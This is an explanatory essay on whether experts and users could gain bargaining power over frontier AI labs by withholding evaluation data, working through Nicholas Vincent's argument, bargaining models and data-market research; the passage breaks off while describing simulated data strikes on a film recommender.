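# Whether withholding evaluation data gives the public real leverage over frontier AI behavior

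## What is evaluation data, and why might withholding it give power over AI labs?

Evaluation data is the material people use to measure an AI model: test questions, reference answers, grades for the model's outputs, and comparisons in which someone picks the better of two answers. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need this data to learn what a new model can do and to convince others of it. Much of it comes from outsiders, including academics, doctors, lawyers, hired contractors and ordinary users. Some researchers argue that these people could bargain over how the models behave by refusing to supply the data or threatening to. This power is called evaluation data leverage.

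Withholding evaluation data might give power over AI labs because many decisions about their models depend on test results. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), buyers use scores to judge qualities they cannot check, investors direct capital toward high scorers, and regulators act on public signals because they cannot observe a model's abilities directly. The EU's AI Act also requires companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk to test them by standardised methods, and several labs have tied their own release decisions to thresholds of measured capability. A lab without credible tests would have a harder time selling even a good model.

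### One test item

A benchmark is a fixed set of evaluation data with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a well-known example, with 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it because leading models had passed 90% on an older benchmark, MMLU, and its scores no longer separated them, which researchers call saturation.

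One question in the exam is about a small paired oval bone in hummingbirds, embedded in the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The model has to say how many paired tendons the bone supports. *Superminds Test* (2026) reprints the reference answer, 6, in an appendix.

The writer of such a question also had to submit the answer, a detailed rationale, the academic subject, and their name and institution. The organisers then tried each question on several leading models and kept only those that the models failed. They logged over 70,000 attempts, sent about 13,000 questions to reviewers with graduate degrees, and ended with the 2,500 public questions and a further private set. Scoring requires no expert, because a model judge (an AI model that grades in place of a person) checks whether the answer matches the reference. The human contribution to this item is one person's knowledge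 of bird anatomy and careful checking by a few reviewers.

Other evaluation data is bulkier. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Each of its 1,320 tasks consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that a professional delivered. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a task takes about seven hours. Because the tasks have no short answer that a machine could check, other professionals compare the model's work with the human's without knowing which is which. A third form, users' votes, is lighter than either. On Arena, a public ranking site, users see two models' answers and vote for one.

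### The same document can train or test

During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its output closer to the examples. During evaluation, the weights stay fixed while someone runs the model on a test and records a score. Training data and evaluation data differ only in how they are used. If a lab trains a model on the hummingbird question and its answer, the model may memorise the 6, and the question then measures memory. Contamination occurs when test material, or something close to it, gets into the training data and inflates the score. The usual protection is a held-out set, which is evaluation data that the model's developer never receives. Phan and colleagues kept their private questions for this purpose.

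Nobody can tell from a document alone whether it is evaluation or training material. In *Evaluation Data Leverage*, a blog post of 1 March 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent concludes that workers who supply data therefore have leverage specific to evaluation only if they know how the data will be used.

An expert who writes a task for an AI lab may not be able to tell whether it will be used for evaluation or training. Suppose an agency asks a contracts lawyer for a hard drafting problem with a solution and a marking scheme. The lab could use the same text in a private test or in its next training run. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes such an arrangement from the seller's side. Brendan Foody heads Mercor, a data vendor, which recruits experts and sells their questions, gradings or training data to labs. Mercor serves labs and other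 businesses from one expert network, with the same evaluation methods and the same infrastructure for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. An expert in a network like that who wanted to refuse only evaluation work would need the vendor to disclose the purpose of each task. Otherwise the expert would have to refuse all the work and lose much more income.

### Suppliers and controllers

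People who write evaluation questions don't necessarily control how they are used. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers attracted them with a $500,000 prize pool ($5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500) and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question. After submission, the organisers chose which questions to publish and which to hold back. The other forms of evaluation data have the same split between those who contribute the data and those who control it.

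| Evaluation data | Who supplies it | Who controls it | What suppliers can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Academics and other subject experts | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | New questions |
| Work tasks and gradings (GDPval) | Hired professionals | OpenAI | New tasks and new gradings |
| Votes between two answers (Arena) | Users of the site | The site's operator | Future votes |
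| Commissioned tests | Contractors | The data vendor, then the lab that buys | Further contracts |

Suppliers of evaluation data cannot take back what they have already handed over, so graders may have more leverage than question writers. A lab can reuse a question until the models have learned to answer it, but a lab that relies on human graders needs them again for every new model. For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three professionals graded each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour.

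People who control a benchmark have a simpler kind of power. Dave and colleagues treat publishing or withholding a benchmark's items as the evaluator's decision alone, and they simulated its effects. When the benchmarks in their artificial market moved from public to private items, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on most of them and widened on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it proves little about real labs. But they are right that the decision belongs to the evaluator, since a benchmark's owner can withhold a finished test at any time, unlike an anatomist who wrote one of its questions.

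Those who control evaluation data also may not share the interests of those who supply it. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that the vendor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. Withholding data from those customers would put nearly all of its revenue at risk. Suppliers are in a similar position in the wider data trade. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 transactions, only six of which mention any share of revenue for contributors, and traces part of the problem to buyers who negotiate with aggregators instead of the people who made the data. Platforms have also begun to rewrite their terms of service to force consent to training, which *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large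 Language Models* (2026) treats as part of a general imbalance of power between individuals and intermediaries. Neither paper is specifically about evaluation, but a contractor who sells a test outright for a lump sum gives up any further claim on it, just as a writer who sells an archive does.

### Tests of capability, tests of safety and values

The hummingbird question tests capability, meaning what a model knows or can do. Tests of safety and values examine how a model behaves, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request or how it answers a moral question on which people disagree. The two kinds of test need different people to supply them. A question about the tail tendons of hummingbirds has to come from one of the very few people who know the subject, and they would agree on the answer. Many people could judge whether a model responded decently to someone in distress, though their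 judgments would differ. Phan and colleagues prohibited open-ended questions, subjective interpretations and any content related to weapons of mass destruction, which excluded much of what a test of values or safety would contain.

The distinction matters because the goal is to influence behavior, while the scarcest data is about capability. A group could withhold safety tests to push for safer models, but then neither the lab nor the public would see the dangers those tests reveal. Withholding capability tests looks more promising, since labs want good capability scores for commercial reasons. But capability data, such as a set of anatomy questions, doesn't itself make a model more honest, so the group could influence behavior only through the terms it negotiates for releasing the data.

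### From data leverage to evaluation data leverage

The idea of withholding evaluation data grew out of the broader concept of data leverage. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) defined this as "the power derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". They were writing about search engines, recommender systems and image classifiers, which depended on clicks, ratings and photographs that the public produced without pay. A group exerts data leverage by taking, or threatening to take, actions with data that harm a company's technology or help a competitor's. They described three such actions, which they called data levers.

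A data strike means withholding or deleting data. Withholding needs almost no legal support, because people can simply stop contributing. Deletion needs a law that lets people demand it, and a guarantee that the company will not keep a model it has already trained on the deleted data. In one precedent from 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both customer photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them. A strike also harms the strikers. For example, someone who stops rating films gets worse recommendations.

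Data poisoning means contributing false or harmful data. Small amounts can do damage. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which suitably altering less than 1% of a training set changed a classifier's performance. But poisoning is deceptive and possibly illegal, and it starts an arms race with the company's engineers. If they detect and delete the bad data, poisoning has the same effect as an ordinary data strike but takes more effort.

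The remaining lever is to help a rival. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht proposed that dissatisfied users give their data to a competitor of the company they want to influence. A fairly small share of users can help a competitor a great deal, because the first data a system receives improves it much more than later data does. On the figures in the 2021 framework, about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance available. The same diminishing returns weaken data strikes, because a small strike against a company with billions of users removes only the data that added least to its system's performance.

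Researchers still work with these concepts. Vincent and his co-workers simulated strikes against recommender systems as early as 2019, and *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends that work to the worst case, in which strikers choose to delete the data whose loss most damages a model.

Evaluation gets little attention in the 2021 framework, which covers data used to "train and operate" a technology. Its levers roughly carry over. Experts can decline to write questions or grade answers, they could in principle submit wrong reference answers, and they could offer their tests only to a lab that accepts their terms. The learning curve carries over much less well. Removing one bird anatomist's writing from a training set of billions of documents will hardly change the model, but a test of bird anatomy can't be made without the only bird anatomist willing to work on it.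 This difference is why some people hope that a few people might do with evaluation what only millions could do with training data.

### Vincent's argument of March 2025

Vincent wrote the post soon after OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. As evidence of its quality, OpenAI cited two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, and an internal evaluation on expert-level tasks, with three examples that supposedly saved four, five and two hours of work.

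Vincent observes that claims like these are comparisons with people. Checking whether ten minutes of machine time equals eight hours of a professional's requires a professional to do the eight hours of work and someone competent to judge both results. The comparison takes more human labour as the output gets longer and more complex.

A more general product also needs a wider range of testers. A small group can cover every situation a vacuum cleaner will be used in, but a research agent is meant for researchers in every field, so a serious test of it has to draw on people from all of those fields. The work it is compared with must also be done by humans alone. Office workers now routinely use language models, and a report that a model half wrote is a poor human baseline. Vincent therefore expects evaluators to be observed by webcam or screen capture as they work, and thinks the public will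 react badly to this if jobs are disappearing at the same time.

Within any one field, the people who can do this work are limited in number and may be able to organise, which would let them bargain over the evaluation contract. Vincent writes that the workers in a field could, without much trouble, make AI's performance there "functionally impossible to measure". Training data offers leverage too, but its strength depends on pending court cases, regulation and unsettled technical questions, so Vincent judged evaluation to be a more stable basis for a movement. The post advises a billionaire interested in AI safety to fund the organising of existing data workers and to tell other knowledge workers about their leverage.

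Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some support to the step about generality. It matches 29 benchmarks against the 923 occupations in the US Department of Labor's classification. Only 208 occupations had even one task with five or more test prompts, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Lawyers' tasks were heavily covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks had barely any coverage. The figures probably understate the true coverage, because Mercor sells tests, picked the 29 benchmarks itself, left out saturated ones and capped the number per job family. Mercor also calls the results provisional, but even with a generous correction, most work has no good public test.

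But that also weakens Vincent's argument. Labs already sell models to people in many of the untested occupations. If court clerks can already buy a product that was never benchmarked on their work, a strike by clerks that prevents such a benchmark would not obviously trouble the labs. Being unable to measure how well its models perform in a field hurts a lab only where a buyer, a regulator or the lab's own engineers insist on the measurement.

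### What would thorough testing cost?

To show how much labour is at stake, Vincent offers what the post calls napkin math. English Wikipedia has almost seven million articles. Suppose a thorough evaluation needs a human-written research report for a tenth of them, that each report takes five hours, and that an expert's hour costs $200:

700,000 reports × 5 hours × $200 per hour = $700 million

Adding a second person to check each report doubles this cost to $1.4 billion. Vincent adds that robust measures of how much experts vary and agree could raise it to tens of billions.

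Every figure here is an assumption, and the total moves in proportion to each. Vincent uses Wikipedia's articles to represent units of human knowledge, acknowledging numerous caveats, but gives no reason for choosing a tenth of them. The five hours come from OpenAI's three examples, which average closer to three hours and forty minutes; at that length the total falls to about $513 million. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites recruiters' advertisements at twice Vincent's rate, which would raise the single-author total to $1.4 billion. Patwardhan and colleagues priced professional time at median US wages. Their averages of $361 for 404 minutes work out at about $54 an hour, which would lower the total to $188 million, though they warn that such highly experienced people probably cost more. The low end of the tens of billions, $10 billion, would pay for about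 fourteen people on every report.

The largest assumption is that a lab would test so much at all. A statistician would sample the topics, and the smallest workable sample directly affects how many people a strike needs. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks with an average value of $391 at median wages, or roughly $517,000 in total. This total excludes an average of five human reviews per task, the grading, and the premium for senior people, so it is not what OpenAI paid. GDPval describes the evaluation as expensive to build and run. Yet even ten or twenty times $517,000 would be a small fraction of $700 million.

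Experts' bargaining power also depends on what a lab loses if they refuse the work, and the estimate only covers what the work would cost if they did it. Labs can evidently pay that much, since Mercor's revenue from model makers in six months of 2026, for training and evaluation work combined, was around $560 million, close to Vincent's figure for the entire exercise. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that labs may want millions of hours of expert time, but weak evidence that they would change a model's behavior to get it.

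### Vincent's limits, and two additions from 2026

Vincent wrote that the leverage "waxes and wanes" with product releases and is greatest just after a new kind of system appears, when buyers want proof and nobody has yet built the tests. Vincent thought professions with strong organisations, such as medicine and law, were most likely to use it. General office workers seemed badly placed because they rarely bargain collectively and typically have no rights over what they produce at work. A large employer could therefore turn its own files and activity logs into evaluation data without asking the people who created them, and Vincent suspected that some firms had already tested Deep Research that way. These workers would have to persuade their employer, who may well be the lab's customer, to withhold the data.

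In March 2026, Vincent conceded on his blog, *On healthy data flow in the AI age*, that larger training sets had made some kinds of data leverage harder to exert, because each person's share of the effect had shrunk. But he argued that as general-purpose models spread into more fields, they increasingly enter areas where a small pool of experts controls both the valuable data and the ability to judge the results. One of ten million contributors to a training set may also be one of only ten people who can evaluate a model in some narrow specialty. He expects labs to try to get around this with licensed, private and synthetic data (material that AI models generate), and thinks these efforts will shift leverage toward whatever remains scarce. Ten people are easier to organise than ten million, but a lab may need to win over only one or two of them.

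The other addition, from April 2026, concerns the relationship between labs and the people whose work they use. Vincent wrote that when labs scraped the web for training text, they took it once and kept no tie to the people who wrote it. Evaluation requires a continuing relationship, because a lab that wants to make a believable claim about a model's skill in medicine or finance repeatedly needs fresh material from people whose identity and competence it can vouch for. Labs are therefore rebuilding the ties they had skipped, mostly through vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Scale, while community projects such as Weval attempt something similar. Vincent sees a choice ahead between precarious gig work under a few dominant firms and a variety of "data guilds" that set standards and negotiate for their members, an aim close to that of *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address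 AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). He grants that guilds could turn into cartels. He also expects that the best tests of 2026 may be prime training material in 2027, so people who agree to supply a test but refuse to train a model would need terms that cover later uses of the data as well as the first.

### What has to be true

A supplier who knows how the material will be used and still controls it has something to withhold. Withholding it gives the supplier power over how frontier models behave only if four further conditions all hold. Even if each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about one time in four.

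1. **Labs want the data.** The missing measurement has to cost a lab something, such as a sale, a regulatory approval or knowledge that its engineers need. Spending on expert work shows a general appetite, but a strike needs it to exist in the strikers' own field, at the time of the strike.

2. **Labs cannot replace it.** If a lab can use old tests, its customers' records, experts in another country or a model judge at tolerable quality, it can wait. The substitute does not have to be as good as the original, only good enough for the decision that the lab has to make.

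3. **Suppliers hold together.** Each expert who refuses gives up pay, and each who defects may earn more because the others are holding out. A cheap substitute makes this worse, since people are less willing to sacrifice income for a strike they expect to lose.

4. **The concession reaches model behavior.** A lab under pressure can offer higher fees, a credit in the paper or better working conditions, and suppliers may reasonably accept. Influence over a model's values or safety requires them to turn down such offers and ask for a change in the model, and then to check that the lab has made it, for which they will need evaluation data of their own.

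## What do bargaining models say about who gets better terms?

The lab's need for the data and its ability to replace the data are the easiest of the four conditions for leverage to quantify. Economists start from what each side would have if the talks failed, which they call its outside option. A lab's outside option is the substitute it would use, and the suppliers' is what they could earn from other work or another buyer. An agreement makes sense only if the two sides together do better with it than without it, and the amount by which they do better is the surplus.

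The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing a surplus in 1950. As the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) explain, the two sides pick the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So if the sides are equally strong and can pay each other in money, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus. Economists allow for unequal strength by changing the shares:

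Suppliers get S + α × (V − L − S)

The lab gets L + (1 − α) × (V − L − S)

V is the total value of an agreement, L is the lab's outside option, and S is the suppliers' outside option. The suppliers' bargaining power, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two sides have equal bargaining power.

Suppose a group of cardiologists can provide evaluation data worth $10 million to a lab, or earn $0.5 million elsewhere. The table compares a good replacement for the data, worth $8 million to the lab after subtracting its cost, with a poor one worth $2 million.

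| | $8 million replacement | $2 million replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus from agreeing | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Suppliers get (equal split) | $1.25 million | $4.25 million |
| Lab keeps | $8.75 million | $5.75 million |
| Most the lab would give up for the data | $2 million | $8 million |

The data is worth the same in both columns, but the good replacement lowers the cardiologists' payment by $3 million, even though the lab never uses it. The cardiologists can also improve their own outside option. If a rival lab offers them $1.5 million and the first lab has the replacement worth $8 million, an equal split of the gains from a deal pays them $1.75 million. If the rival offers more than $2 million, they should sell to the rival, because the first lab would rather use its replacement than match the offer.

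Nash's rule is a benchmark for a reasonable settlement, but it predicts particular settlements poorly, partly because it doesn't explain what determines α. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers, and the more patient side gets more. If a delayed deal loses value three times as fast for the cardiologists as for the lab, and offers follow each other quickly, the cardiologists get only a quarter of the surplus, which is $875,000 with the $8 million replacement.

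Freelancers with rent to pay are usually less patient than a large company, but a lab with a launch date may be in a hurry too. A lab that posts an hourly rate for individuals to accept or reject isn't really bargaining, so the suppliers' α is close to zero and they earn little more than they could elsewhere, however valuable their work is.

### Asking for a change in behavior

Now suppose the cardiologists ask for no fee, but want the lab to change how its model responds to people who describe chest pain. The change costs the lab money in engineering, computing or lost users. With the $8 million replacement, the lab accepts only if the change costs less than $2 million, while with the $2 million replacement, it accepts if the change costs less than $8 million.

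These amounts are ceilings, and an equal bargain would normally end below them. If the cardiologists value each dollar the lab spends on the change as much as a dollar of pay, an equal split gives them a change costing $1.25 million when the lab has the good replacement, or $4.25 million when it has the poor one. If the change is all-or-nothing and costs $3 million, the lab would refuse it with the good replacement available but might accept it with only the poor one.

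The ceiling depends on the value of one set of data, but the cost of a behavior change can depend on the lab's whole business. OpenAI reported revenue of more than $3.5 billion in 2024, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. A change that lost 1% of that revenue could cost around $35 million, and no lab would accept that for data worth $10 million, even if it couldn't replace the data. Suppliers would do better to ask for narrow changes in their own field, or to pool their data with suppliers in many other fields.

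The lab can also offer cash. Suppose a change would cost the lab $1.5 million and be worth $20 million to the public, but only $200,000 to the cardiologists. The lab can offer the cardiologists $1.4 million to drop the demand, which leaves both sides better off, and the formula doesn't count the public's loss.

### Why separate sellers do badly

So far the cardiologists have negotiated as one group. Suppose instead that they belong to two hospitals that negotiate separately. Each hospital can write a test that would be worth $9 million to the lab by itself, but the two tests overlap, so together they are worth only $10 million. The lab's only alternative to these tests is the poor replacement, and each hospital's outside option is worth $250,000.

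Once the lab expects to get one hospital's test, the other hospital's test adds only $1 million in value. Each hospital therefore bargains over a surplus of $750,000 and gets $625,000, for a total of $1.25 million. If they had bargained together, they would have got $4.25 million. Bargaining separately costs them $3 million, the same amount they lost when the lab had a good replacement, because each hospital's test is now a good replacement for the other's.

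Economists have studied a similar effect in personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) showed that people who share their data with a platform also reveal information about others, which lowers the price of everyone's data. VoxEU's summary of the paper, *Can we have too much data*, gives an example with two users who are very alike. The platform values information about a user at 1, and the first user values her privacy at 1/2, so she sells. Her data reveals almost everything about the second user, who now has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But that sale would expose the first user as well, so she can't charge much either. The platform gets both users' data for approximately zero, although both care about privacy. Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily raise the price.

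Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, worked out how quickly the price falls. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that uses it to set prices. The intermediary only has to compensate each consumer for the harm of revealing their own data when everyone else has already revealed theirs:

Payment to one consumer = 3/8 × (G with everyone's data − G without that consumer's data)

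G is the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the data explains. If all consumers have the same taste, and each person's data measures it with an error as variable as the taste itself, G is N/(N + 1) for N consumers. The intermediary then passes on to consumers 37.5% of what the firm pays when there are two consumers, 1.5% when there are ten, and 0.015% when there are a hundred.

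In evaluation, too, a lab pays for what each person's data adds to the data it can already get. As interchangeable experts multiply, they lose anything they could earn above the minimum they would accept. Their work won't become free, because a cardiologist could spend the hours on other paid work and so expects to be paid for them. The privacy part of this argument doesn't apply to evaluation, since a cardiologist loses no privacy when a colleague writes a similar test.

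The effect depends on the data being interchangeable. If a regulator wanted evidence on both adults and children, and each hospital could test only one, either hospital could block approval alone. Separate sellers would then be in a strong position, and the lab might prefer to deal with them as a single group.

Data can be irreplaceable and still be too small a contribution to give its owner leverage. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes this point about training data, where the economically important unit is often a whole corpus or category of works rather than a single work. Benchmarks are far smaller, but one of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam still changes a model's score by at most 0.04 percentage points. The anatomist who wrote its hummingbird question therefore has almost no leverage over the benchmark, even if nobody else could have written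 the question. The anatomist matters only to a lab that wants to test bird anatomy.

### A dominant buyer

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which the buyer has most of the power. A single AI firm buys training content from many creators. It sets a price per unit of effort for each creator, and the creators then choose how hard to work. More effort makes the firm's AI model more precise, which raises the firm's revenue.

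Suppose a creator's work is independent of everyone else's, so each unit of effort adds 1 to the firm's revenue. Supplying h units costs the creator (c/2) × h², where c measures how quickly effort becomes tiring or expensive. To get h units, the firm has to offer c × h per unit. The efficient amount is h = 1/c, where the creator's cost of supplying one more unit, c × h, equals the 1 it adds to revenue. But the firm pays the higher price on every unit it buys, so its total bill is c × h² and one more unit adds 2 × c × h to that bill. The firm stops buying when this added expense reaches 1, at h = 1/(2c). The creator therefore does half the efficient amount of work and receives half of what each unit is worth.

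Creators who follow common trends come closer to the efficient level of effort than original creators do, supplying about 79% of it in a very large market made up only of trend-followers. Their work overlaps so much that the efficient amount from each is already small, and the firm saves little by cutting it further. Dai and colleagues call the gap between the two groups the "originality penalty". The firm's market power discourages original creators more, even though the firm doesn't necessarily pay them less per unit. The loss comes from the buyer's power, and the overlap between creators determines who bears it.

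This result counts against the idea that rare expertise brings leverage by itself, since the people with the most distinctive knowledge lose the most. However, it follows from the assumption that one buyer sets every price and creators can only respond. An expert who can turn to a rival lab is in a better position. The real market is somewhere between these two cases. Of the 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three, or 45% in total. Most of those deals concern existing content such as news and images, so they are only a rough guide to the market for evaluation. Coordination could also shift the balance. Vincent noted in *Evaluation Data Leverage* that AI companies acting together could push experts' rates down, and that intermediaries acting together could push them up.

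Dai and colleagues also looked at a market where the firm can't tell original creators from other sellers before buying, so it has to offer everyone the same price. As overlapping content accumulates and loses its value, the price can't settle above the highest possible value of a unit of original work multiplied by the original creators' share of all sellers. If one seller in ten is an original creator, the firm pays at most a tenth of that value, and original creators with better offers elsewhere leave. This is probably less of a problem for evaluation data, because data vendors check credentials and can pay by specialty.

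### Negotiating through an intermediary

Dai and colleagues propose countering the buyer's power with a data intermediary that negotiates for all the creators at once. It uses the Nash formula, so the creators as a group get their outside options plus a share α of the surplus. The intermediary then divides that share according to how much each creator contributed, which removes the penalty on originality.

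A price per unit alone would not work here. When creators' work is independent, a price high enough to induce efficient effort gives them the entire value of the data and leaves the AI firm with a loss equal to the intermediary's running costs, so the firm would reject the deal. The proposed contract therefore adds a fixed sum, which either side can pay the other, so that both do at least as well as they would without a deal.

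The intermediary in this model knows each creator's originality and effort, knows everyone's outside option, and represents its members faithfully. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal "should not be viewed as a definitive policy solution". They defend full information as a benchmark because a market that fails when everyone is fully informed will also fail when they aren't.

The bigger limitation for a data strike is that the modeller chooses α. If α is 0.5, the creators get half the surplus, but the model doesn't explain how a scattered group of people would get from 0 to 0.5, or allow for some of them making separate deals. It shows how a strong intermediary could divide the gains, but assumes that the intermediary is already strong.

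Pricing would also be difficult. Dai and colleagues compare their intermediary with music licensing organisations such as ASCAP and BMI. They expect that prices for existing content can start from what consumers have long paid for it, but that pricing will get harder once people produce content mainly for AI. Evaluation data already has this problem, since hardly anyone outside the AI industry would buy a marking scheme for a chatbot's legal drafting. A guild of evaluators would have to estimate what its tests are worth to a lab, and the lab would have an incentive to understate their value.

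### When the lab can hire someone else

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a data owner's refusal directly. In its model, a content company and an AI firm compete for the same users. The company first decides how much of its data to share, and the AI firm then decides how much data to buy from outside experts. Users go to the company only for what the AI firm hasn't obtained from either source.

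In the paper's main example, all the users together are worth 1 to whoever has them, and a full set of expert data costs the AI firm 0.32. The price of sharing is −0.1 per unit, so the company pays the AI firm to take its data. Refusing would be worse for the company. If it shares nothing, the AI firm buys the full set from experts, wins all the users and ends up with 0.68, while the company gets zero.

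The company does best by sharing 68% of its data. That leaves only 32% of users for the AI firm to win, so more expert data would cost the firm as much as it brings in, and the firm doesn't buy any. The company pays 0.068 to keep those users and ends up with 0.252, while the AI firm gets 0.748.

The result depends heavily on the cost of outside experts. If a full set of expert data cost 0.80 instead of 0.32, the company would have to share only 20% of its data and would end up with 0.78. This is somewhat encouraging for people withholding evaluation data, because the outside experts a lab would hire belong to the same professions as the people on strike. A strike that many of them joined would both withhold the strikers' own data and raise the cost of the lab's outside option. A cheap synthetic test would lower that cost, to the extent that it was good enough to replace the experts.

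Other parts of the model don't apply to evaluation data. Most evaluators don't run a product that competes with the lab, so they have no reason to pay it to accept their tests. The model also fixes the price in advance, and the AI firm has to take whatever the company offers, so the two don't bargain in the usual sense. In the main version, the experts' data fully duplicates the company's. With less overlap, Taitler and colleagues found that deals in which the AI firm pays can benefit both sides.

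### The case for bargaining over information in general

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue more broadly that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should negotiate jointly over the information that goes into AI. They start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 information paradox. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Information is also nearly free to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero.

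Producers have got by because something limited copying or competition, such as copyright, secrecy, public funding or the difficulty of extracting useful insights from many documents. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect AI to remove much of that difficulty. Public information will then be most useful to whoever has the most capital to exploit it, which could concentrate wealth and power in very few hands.

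Under one proposal, trusted organisations would hold their members' information and release it carefully in return for payment, reports on how companies use it, and limits on what companies build with it. The proposal covers evaluation only briefly, but its argument is good. Testing a very capable system for dangers requires information the system hasn't seen. If a few companies control nearly all valuable information, nobody outside them can run such tests. This is a reason to keep some evaluation data from the labs even if withholding it never wins a concession.

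Arrow's paradox is also less severe for evaluation data than for most information. A supplier can keep the questions, run the lab's model on them and sell only the results. The lab can judge the supplier by the quality of its past reports. This protection is incomplete, because the questions usually pass through the lab's servers during the test, but it is more than a novelist has when selling a novel for training, since the lab must be given the text.

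The paper considers regulation and openly released models as alternatives to collective bargaining. It argues that regulation probably would not be enough, because AI companies have the political influence to resist it, rules respond slowly and cover too little, and governments struggle to coordinate. It also argues that openly released models probably would not spread power widely, because the best closed models may stay ahead and making money from open models takes capital.

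The paper's objection to regulation also applies to its own plan. It calls for regulators to confirm that joint bargaining doesn't violate competition law, and suggests that legal concerns may be the most fundamental obstacle. Labs with enough influence to block safety rules might well block this confirmation too. A narrow exemption may be easier to win than a full set of AI regulations, but the paper doesn't show this or estimate how much a coalition could gain.

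### Making a lab keep its promise

If the suppliers win a change in behavior, they still have to make it last. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who obtains data can copy it at almost no cost. Once the cardiologists have handed over their test, they can't usefully take it back, but the lab's promise still costs it something every month. In the formula, delivery raises the lab's outside option to the full $10 million, so it no longer needs the agreement. Only its reputation, a possible lawsuit and its need for future data give it a reason to keep its word.

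For a similar reason, Dai and colleagues rejected a possible contract in which an AI firm collects a fee from creators first and pays them generous wages later. A profit-maximising firm would have no incentive to pay the wages once it had the fee.

The cardiologists could guard against a broken promise by delivering the data in stages. Suppose the lab has only the poor replacement, so the cardiologists' data is worth $8 million more to it. They split the data into four quarterly batches worth $2 million each, and the change in behavior costs the lab $1 million a quarter. If the lab received all the data on the first day, it could save $4 million over the year by breaking its promise. If it must keep the promise for a full quarter before receiving each batch, it gains a net $1 million each quarter by complying. After the fourth batch, it has no reason to keep complying.

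Staged delivery works less well when the batches overlap. If four quarterly batches are worth $4 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million to the lab, and the change it promised costs $1.5 million a quarter, the lab will drop the promise after the second batch. Suppliers need to keep producing something the lab still wants. This is easier with evaluation data than with training data, because every new model has to be graded again.

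Most current data deals don't work this way. Only three of the 73 public deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* involve recurring payments, and lump sums are common. Reddit's $60 million-a-year deal with Google is closer to staged delivery, since a platform can in principle cut off a feed of new posts. But that power belonged to Reddit, and the volunteers who wrote the posts received none of its licensing income.

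Intermediaries create a further risk. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, the intermediary can't commit to withholding data from the buyer after consumers have signed up. A data vendor could likewise accept tests from cardiologists on the condition that they be used only for evaluation, and later sell them for training.

Staged delivery is also risky for the lab, which might comply for three months only for the suppliers to demand more before they release the next batch. An escrow arrangement, which *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* lists among the tools that collective bargaining needs, could protect both sides. A third party would hold each batch and release it once the model behaved as promised on an agreed test, which would itself have to be a held-out set.

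Suppliers could also keep the questions and run the test themselves on each new model. They could then stop as soon as the lab breaks its promise, leaving it with only old scores. But a lab will pay less for a score it can't investigate, because engineers who want to fix a model usually need to see the questions it got wrong.

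## What have simulations of data strikes found?

The most a company would give up for people's data is what an agreement is worth to it minus what it could get without one. Researchers estimate part of that difference by simulating data strikes. They delete the imaginary strikers' contributions from a dataset, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) did this for film recommendations in *Data Strikes*.

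### Strikes against a film recommender

The simulations used data from MovieLens, a site where people rate films from one to five stars. One dataset has 1 million ratings from 6,040 users, and the other has 20 million ratings from about 138,000 users. A standard algorithm learned from four-fifths of the ratings and predicted the rest.

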